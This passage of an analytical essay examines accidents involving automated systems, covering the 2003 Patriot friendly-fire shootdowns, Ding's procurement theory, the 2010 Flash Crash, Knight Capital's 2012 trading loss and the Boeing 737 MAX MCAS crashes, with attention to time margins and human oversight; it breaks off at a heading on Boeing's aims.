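During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. But they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery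 after the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it descended, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew fired after the battery received no answer.

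The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, based on many missile types from around the world, were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could see little of the wider air traffic.

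According to the Ministry, the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a study of the shootdowns, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different parts of the event, but even a minute leaves little time to consult anyone else.

The Ministry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a faster response would not have helped. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the crew. They had to weigh these risks using a display that wrongly showed a missile, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded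 the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The Defense Science Board thought this largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not the war of 2003. The 30-day campaign involved nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. A crew that fired at everything the system classified as a missile would then have been wrong half the time.

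### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to interference between radars. At battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of engagements gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

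A news report in the AI Incident Database gives a simpler version, based on Central Command's summary, in which the battery mistook the jet for a missile and headquarters made the same mistake. If Hawley's version is right, this shootdown best fits Perrow's theory. The false track, the standby rule, the automatic mode and the seeker combined in a way the officer did not foresee, and there was almost no time to recover after the launch. The standby rule was also a safety measure, yet it caused the battery to fire when it was ordered only to prepare.

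The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This raised Perrow's dilemma about central control because, as Hawley notes, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. As it turned out, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People with this bias monitor the system less carefully and tend to accept whatever it recommends. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

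The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran the battle almost alone, which was reasonable because the alternative was a nuclear strike and few friendly aircraft flew that high. The Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where misidentification was much more likely. Its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, and operators had few opportunities to influence an engagement.

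When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But Scuds were too fast for the more manual setting, so crews switched to automatic in 1991. The Army took the results as proof that the system worked, although critics later disputed how many Scuds it had hit. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and reduced their training. The remaining training consisted largely of what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills". By 2003 the system had also become more complicated.

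"Bias" may therefore be a misleading word for the actions of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had little independent information and followed their training. Hawley similarly traces the operators' shortcomings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and reports that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything. This is Hawley's own account, but other evidence shows that the Army knew of the weakness in identification. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that exercises in the region had already revealed "too many points of failure". The Defense Science Board had seen the same problem in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that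 nobody had fixed it.

### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the answer lies in how the US military buys software. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that both Perrow's theory and the rival theory of high reliability organisations concentrate on systems already in use. His own "software development lifecycle theory" starts with the contract. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor then designs and writes the software, and operators try it only in the final tests, when the basic design is expensive to change.

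Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing controls and displays because they don't know how operators work. Weaknesses stay hidden because nobody who understands the real conditions has looked for them. And when operators do find a problem, it is too late or too costly to fix it.

Ding's main example of a confusing display is the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the US cruiser *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. The display showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work this out by comparing readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, told Ding that he had argued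 unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Its 153-page investigation of the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

Jaffe was recalling an argument from decades earlier, and concedes that managers had some good objections, including limited display space and the risk of overloading operators with information. A rival explanation is that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of a plane that was descending. This looks like the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow described. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen it and added an alert.

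Ten sailors died when the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. The ship had touch-screen steering with a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take control, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts when it modernised the system. Crews it surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the *McCain*'s crew also lacked training and was badly short of sleep. The captain had been using backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Ding uses this to question the high reliability theorists' faith in operators who depart from procedure.

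Ding uses the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of known problems that nobody fixed. The contractor, Raytheon, had followed the waterfall method, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the claim that this left operators to cope with the system's weaknesses. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes the F-16, while Hawley counts two in 11.

As a contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when US forces and their allies flew out more than 120,000 people. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which had built the tool in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The number of flights overloaded the tool, and it began to fail. Within 12 hours, Kessel Run's engineers had made several fixes, testing them on a separate copy while liaison officers talked to the planners.

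### What four cases can prove

The cases show that poor contact between designers and operators can contribute to an accident. They cannot show how often it does, or that the waterfall method raises the risk. The US military has built most of its software with the waterfall method, so most of its software accidents would involve that method even if it made no difference. A proper test would compare accident rates for similar systems built with and without the waterfall method. The Patriot force that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 had also engaged every ballistic missile it was supposed to stop, using software built by the same process.

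Kabul is a weak comparison. It was one operation lasting 17 days, and a planning tool doesn't have to identify a target in seconds. Ding acknowledges that the record is short and that a failure would have had different consequences, such as an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. He also doubts that continuous changes would suit nuclear command and control. Kessel Run's software did fail, and the case shows that its engineers could recover quickly, but they had 12 hours to do it and no Patriot crew had that long.

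Dhahran, which Ding uses as an illustration outside his four cases, fits his theory less well than he suggests. He writes that the Army did not prioritize the fix because specialists doubted that crews would run the system for so long. GAO confirms that they doubted this but attributes the late delivery to transport. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict and corrected the clock five days after the Israeli data arrived, so the system had not become too hard to change. Consulting operators in the 1970s might not have helped, because they too would have expected to move every few hours. The failure in February 1991 was that the people with the data never asked the crews how long they were running their batteries.

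Procurement also explains only part of the Tornado's loss. Of the eight factors the Ministry of Defence listed, the broad missile criteria most clearly concern the Patriot's software. The others include the rules of engagement, the routes aircraft followed and the fault in the Tornado's own equipment.

Ding writes that the development process can be the reason a military ends up with complex, tightly coupled systems, though he does not claim to replace Perrow's account. Reason had named designers and managers as sources of latent failures, and Ding explains how one way of buying software might produce these failures and keep them in place. Hawley combines the procurement explanation with Perrow's, blaming the "irreversible waterfall" of military procurement while also calling the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense.

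Not all three incidents were normal accidents. Dhahran was not, because the Army understood the fault and a restart would have cured it. The Tornado shootdown involved several interacting failures, but it does not meet Perrow's strict definition because the Army had known for years that the Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft and had not tried hard enough to fix this. The F/A-18 shootdown comes closest to a normal accident. Operators with a say in the design might well have asked for a warning that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready, but they would have been less likely to foresee that the Patriots' own radars would create a false missile on the screen.

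## The Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

The trading programs in a stock market belong to many competing firms that keep their methods secret, whereas the Patriot radars that interfered with one another in 2003 belonged to the same army. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, such programs helped drive the Dow Jones index of leading US shares down by about 1,000 points in under five minutes, and the index regained nearly all of that in the next 15 minutes. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading because of a mistake it made in updating its own software.

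### How prices couple firms

Two firms that have no contract with each other are still coupled if their programs react to the same price. When one firm sells, the price falls. If the other firm's program sells whenever the price falls, it pushes the price down further, and the first program may then sell again. This can happen in a fraction of a second, which leaves no slack for a person to step in. Neither firm can see the connection, because neither knows the other's program.

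*When Finance Meets Physics*, a 2014 paper on trading speed, contrasts market makers, who steady the price by offering to buy when others want to sell, with momentum traders, who sell because the price is already falling. Arbitrageurs connect separate markets. If a contract that tracks an index becomes cheaper than the shares in the index, they buy the contract and sell the shares until the two prices match. This usually keeps prices consistent, but it also carries a fall from one market into the other.

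In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Weatherall apply Perrow's theory to markets and add that firms' models rely on similar inputs and assumptions. Many firms also use the same kind of safety check to stop trading when something looks wrong, so they are likely to stop at the same time.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to its summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically on the Chicago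 Mercantile Exchange (CME). By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press named as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

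A limit of 9% of trading volume restrains a seller only if volume reliably indicates how many people want to buy. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though no more people want to own them.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold positions for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold in total. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the fund for buyers. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, and the fund's program sped up in response to the volume. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

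From 2:45:13, the fast traders mostly bought from and sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

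Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically when prices fell sharply, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, or whether some catastrophe had happened. Many firms withdrew from the market altogether. Orders to sell kept arriving, including automatic ones that small investors had set up to limit their losses. With no real buyers left, some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post only because they must always quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

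Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled them.

For the people at these firms, a rough time margin starts at 2:41, when the steep fall began. Share trading broke down about 4 minutes later. Most prices were sensible again by about 3:00, once firms had checked their data and returned, which makes the response latency about 19 minutes:

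4 − 19 = −15 minutes

### The argument over the cause

Waddell & Reed objected that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily and that about 250 firms were trading E-minis during the fall, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported that several market participants doubted the order had caused the crash.

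The regulators' figures support both sides. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, leaving about 40,000 for the next six minutes. Prices rose during those six minutes despite the faster selling, so the market must have been in a very different state before 2:45. But long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net before the pause, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, long-term selling and buying would have been roughly equal, provided everyone else had behaved the same way.

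In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used CFTC records that identified the account behind every trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tend to take the last few contracts on offer at one price just before the price moves, and then trade at the next. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. In a falling market it uses up the remaining offers to buy, so the price drops faster and other programs trade even faster.

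In April 2015 the police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. He had been "spoofing", which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program kept sell orders a few price steps above the best available price and moved them whenever the market came near. On 6 May 2010 these orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

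The admission was part of a settlement, so it is weak evidence of how much difference Sarao made. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate paper with the same title, examined his effect using the complete millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders. It found that order imbalances far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. The timing also counts against that explanation, because Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and his co-authors favour the regulators' explanation, a badly executed large order in an unsettled market, but concede that nobody can rule out that some firms' programs detected Sarao's orders and withdrew. Sarao helped the authorities identify other cheats, and a judge sentenced him to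 a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

Clearfield and Weatherall think the search for a culprit is a mistake. They compare the market to a sandpile, which can reach a state in which any ordinary grain may start an avalanche. They argue that such crashes would be much more common if one large order or one manipulator could move the market by 5%. This is a good reason to examine the state of the market, but the trigger may matter too. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which either a smaller sell order or fewer fast traders greatly reduced the fall. And if any ordinary order can start a crash, the theory gives no way to tell when the market is nearing that state.

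Price gaps between exchanges may give warning of a flash crash, according to *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article on research by Bart Zhou Yueshen, an economist at the business school INSEAD. He and Albert Menkveld found that prices of the same security on different exchanges drifted apart just before the 2010 crash, because arbitrage between the exchanges had broken down. The securities affected first were also the first to crash. Yueshen suggests that tracking these gaps might give investors 3 to 10 minutes' notice. The evidence comes mainly from one crash, and the two economists call it "suggestive" in their paper's abstract. Still, it suggests that tight coupling may not fully explain the crash. The links that carried the selling from futures into shares also gave sellers access to buyers elsewhere, and the large fund suffered when those links failed.

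### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight's loss began with the firm's own software, and its cause is much less open to dispute. The main source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

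SMARS contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on. This fault stayed latent for seven years.

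In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code and switched it on with an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag had previously switched on Power Peg, so reusing it was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on all eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

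The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight's system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had read the first email as soon as it arrived and taken an hour to find and update the eighth server, the time margin would have been 29 minutes.

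Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent out child orders in an endless stream. From just 212 parent orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. The eventual loss, divided by the time the orders ran, was:

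$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

That is about $170,000 a second. It is an average, because Knight's final loss also depended on how it disposed of the shares.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders once the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind as trading volume rose.

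While SMARS continued to trade, the technology team tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. The SEC does not give their reasoning, but undoing the latest change is a common first step when a system fails after an update. On these servers, only the new code had prevented the flag from switching on Power Peg. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so the seven servers began to malfunction like the eighth. As at Three Mile Island, people acted on a wrong diagnosis and made the harm grow faster.

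Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders without any diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Harm began as soon as the market opened, so the margin from that point was about minus 45 minutes. Even with a 5-minute response, Knight would have lost roughly $51 million at the average rate.

In 37 of the stocks, Knight's orders made up over half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the company merged with another trading firm in 2013.

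Three decisions, made in 2003, 2005 and 2012, had each done no harm alone but combined in a way nobody at Knight expected. That resembles a normal accident, but the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

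### Speed for the traders, stability for the market

No firm wanted the Flash Crash. Yueshen estimates that the fund that was selling lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading while the markets were disconnected. Its use of the 9% rule was an assumption mismatch. The rule relied on high volume as a sign of many buyers, and if the fund had known that fast traders were passing the same contracts around, it would surely have slowed its selling.

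Better information would not have brought the fast traders into agreement with everyone else, because a firm that knew the others were about to sell would have had more reason to sell first. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that a fast firm can see that a price is about to move and trade just ahead of slower customers, who then pay more or receive less. Traditional market makers lose money this way too, so they keep smaller holdings and can absorb less of a large sale. Each fast firm gains from its speed while everyone shares the resulting fragility, which is a value mismatch even though nobody built it into the market deliberately.

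The stakes for the two sides are hard to establish. Kirilenko and his co-authors could not estimate what fast trading cost market makers because the CFTC closed off academic access to the data after they published their first results. They also doubt that brief crashes do much lasting damage to the market's ability to allocate money and risk, though such crashes shake confidence. Exchanges had an interest in trading volume as well as stability, since they earn fees when people trade. Two weeks after the crash, CME's Duffy (2010) gave the US Senate written testimony with a section headed "The CME Markets Functioned Properly on May 6, 2010". This was true in the narrow sense that CME's own safeguard worked as designed.

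There is less sign of a value mismatch at Knight. The SEC approved the exchange's new programme only four weeks before it started, so staff may have been rushed, but the SEC's order against Knight does not record anyone choosing speed over safety. The firm's narrow response to the 2011 loss suggests that it ranked controls below other work, but nobody there stood to gain from leaving the eighth server as it was. A forgotten fault, automated orders and a slow response are enough to explain the 2012 loss.

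### Do pauses and checks work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move too far. It temporarily decouples the market so that one program's sales cannot immediately set off another's. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them.

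In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the country for five minutes. The SEC extended the trial to more shares and some funds that September. The markets later adopted "limit up/limit down" rules, which block trades outside a permitted price range but let trading continue within it. These rules should prevent a one-cent trade in a $40 share.

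The regulators cited CME's five-second pause as evidence that halts can work. Five seconds is too short for people to investigate, but it is long enough for programs to reset and new offers to arrive. Prices recovered so soon after the pause that a connection seems likely. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after CME's pause, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could finally tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause and the labels may both have been necessary.

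The pauses that individual firms had built into their own programs made the crash on 6 May worse. An exchange's halt stops buyers and sellers together, but when a market maker's program halts, its offers to buy disappear while other people's sell orders keep coming. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers. Kirilenko and his co-authors therefore recommend short pauses across a whole market, followed by an auction in which everyone submits orders before trading resumes.

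Exchanges can cause the same problem if they do not coordinate. Staff slides from that May (SEC and CFTC, 2010) list two examples from the afternoon of the crash. The New York Stock Exchange was slowing trading in more and more individual shares, and exchanges were declaring "self help", which lets them stop sending orders to an exchange that responds too slowly. A commentary from the data company IHS Markit, *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo*, blames poorly coordinated circuit breakers for much of the market's vulnerability. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* found that measures of how widely trading was scattered across venues helped explain the extreme price moves. It predicted that the reforms would help but would not rule out another flash crash.

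Later events support that caution. On 24 August 2015, the limit up/limit down rules halted trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The halts made it hard for arbitrageurs to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that the breaker itself caused prices to fall further, because investors rushed to sell before the second limit could stop them from trading.

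Circuit breakers triggered by price moves would also have missed much of Knight's error, because its orders did not move the price far in many of the stocks. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, addresses this kind of fault by requiring brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they are erroneous or duplicate, or would take the firm past a set financial limit.

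The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when SMARS malfunctioned. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. Most of the controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault multiplied orders as SMARS sent them out. The SEC suggested a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it had lost in 70 seconds of trading, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

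## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing assumed that pilots of its new airliner, the 737 MAX, would start to correct a certain fault in the flight controls within about four seconds, whereas Knight Capital had never worked out how quickly its staff could stop a faulty program. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer hold it up.

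### What MCAS was for

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner dating from 1967, with larger engines mounted in a different position. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, explains that the new engines affected the handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing dealt with part of this problem through aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to deal with the rest. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could move to it without simulator training.

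MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Pilots normally adjust it, or "trim" it, with an electric switch so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. When the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up, MCAS worked like this:

1. It took the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
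2. If the angle was too high, it moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. If the pilot used the electric trim, MCAS stopped and reset.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

Normally, the sensor's reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would stop. But the faulty sensor always read far too high, so the cycle continued however low the nose went.

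### How MCAS came to rely on one sensor

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6°. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the stall requirements of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.81° in three seconds, or 0.27° a second, so the longest single push became much longer:

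0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2 seconds

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds

The original MCAS would have finished its push before a pilot who took four seconds to respond began correcting it. After Boeing changed the system, the push could continue for five seconds beyond that point. Boeing had tested a false activation in the simulator only up to 0.6°, and it did not reassess the system after the change.

Boeing had rated a false activation as a "major" hazard, meaning it might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The two higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required formal analyses of what happens when a single part fails. KNKT thought these analyses could have exposed the weakness. Boeing chose the lower rating because it expected pilots to cope, and as a result it examined the sensor less closely.

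Some Boeing employees did ask about MCAS's weak points. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. In 2015, one of Boeing's "authorized representatives", employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the change to MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor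 or could activate repeatedly.

### Two flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor because earlier flights had shown faulty speed and altitude readings. The sensor read about 21° too high. KNKT found that the test required after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer, who had not recorded the test values, said the aircraft had passed, but the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

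On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, the nose kept dropping, and the first officer said the column was "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two switches to cut electric power to the stabilizer trim, and the crew trimmed by hand with a wheel. When he turned the power back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

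The captain continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active. In the aircraft's log he listed disagreements in the speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the dives or the cutout switches. He also reported the speed and altitude problems to the airline, where the duty manager thought they were routine faults. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines behind the speed and altitude instruments and cleared the aircraft to fly.

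The crew the next morning took off with the same sensor and did not discuss the previous flight's problems. MCAS activated more than 20 times. For most of the flight the captain countered it with the electric trim and roughly held altitude, while the first officer struggled to find and complete a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The crew had reported a "flight control problem" but had not declared an emergency, and air traffic control told them to change heading eight times.

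Near the end, the captain handed over control without explaining how much trimming he had been doing. MCAS ran for eight seconds and the trim setting fell from 5.4 to 3.4 units (lower means more nose-down). The first officer's correction brought it back only to 3.6. Each further activation started with the trim further nose-down than the last. The aircraft was still descending when the pull on the column reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands.

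### Four seconds or ten

Boeing based its assumption about response time on FAA guidance, which allows one second for a pilot to notice a fault and three more to react. In one guidance document that KNKT cites, these are the minimum times test pilots must wait before correcting a fault, so that the test is not too easy. In its safety assessment, Boeing instead counted on crews to respond within about that time.

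In November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding, that a response slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic, in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. If 10 seconds is the time to harm, Boeing's assumed response leaves a comfortable time margin:

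10 − (1 + 3) = 6 seconds

The margin is negative if we use the test pilot's actual response time. Ten seconds is only a rough limit, because it comes from simulations of single activations and Boeing first recorded it before making MCAS more powerful. But Boeing had no good reason to expect an airline crew that had never heard of MCAS to respond more than twice as fast as its own test pilot.

On Lion Air flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, faster than the four seconds Boeing had assumed. But pulling on the column did not stop MCAS, which ran for 10 seconds before he used the electric trim. The second time, he took 8 seconds to trim. KNKT considered the delay understandable because the pilots were reacting to a heavier column and did not know MCAS existed.

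The previous evening's crew had also pulled back within two or three seconds, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, 55 times the four seconds Boeing allowed. They survived because they kept enough control of the aircraft to give themselves that time. The crew of flight 610 never reached a diagnosis, so it is clear that they had too little time, but not how much more they needed. Boeing's assumption covered the time to detect the fault and begin to act, and left almost nothing for diagnosis. That might have been reasonable if one clear warning had pointed to one procedure, but the crews had a stall warning, conflicting instruments and several other alerts, none of which identified MCAS or the sensor.

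### What Boeing wanted

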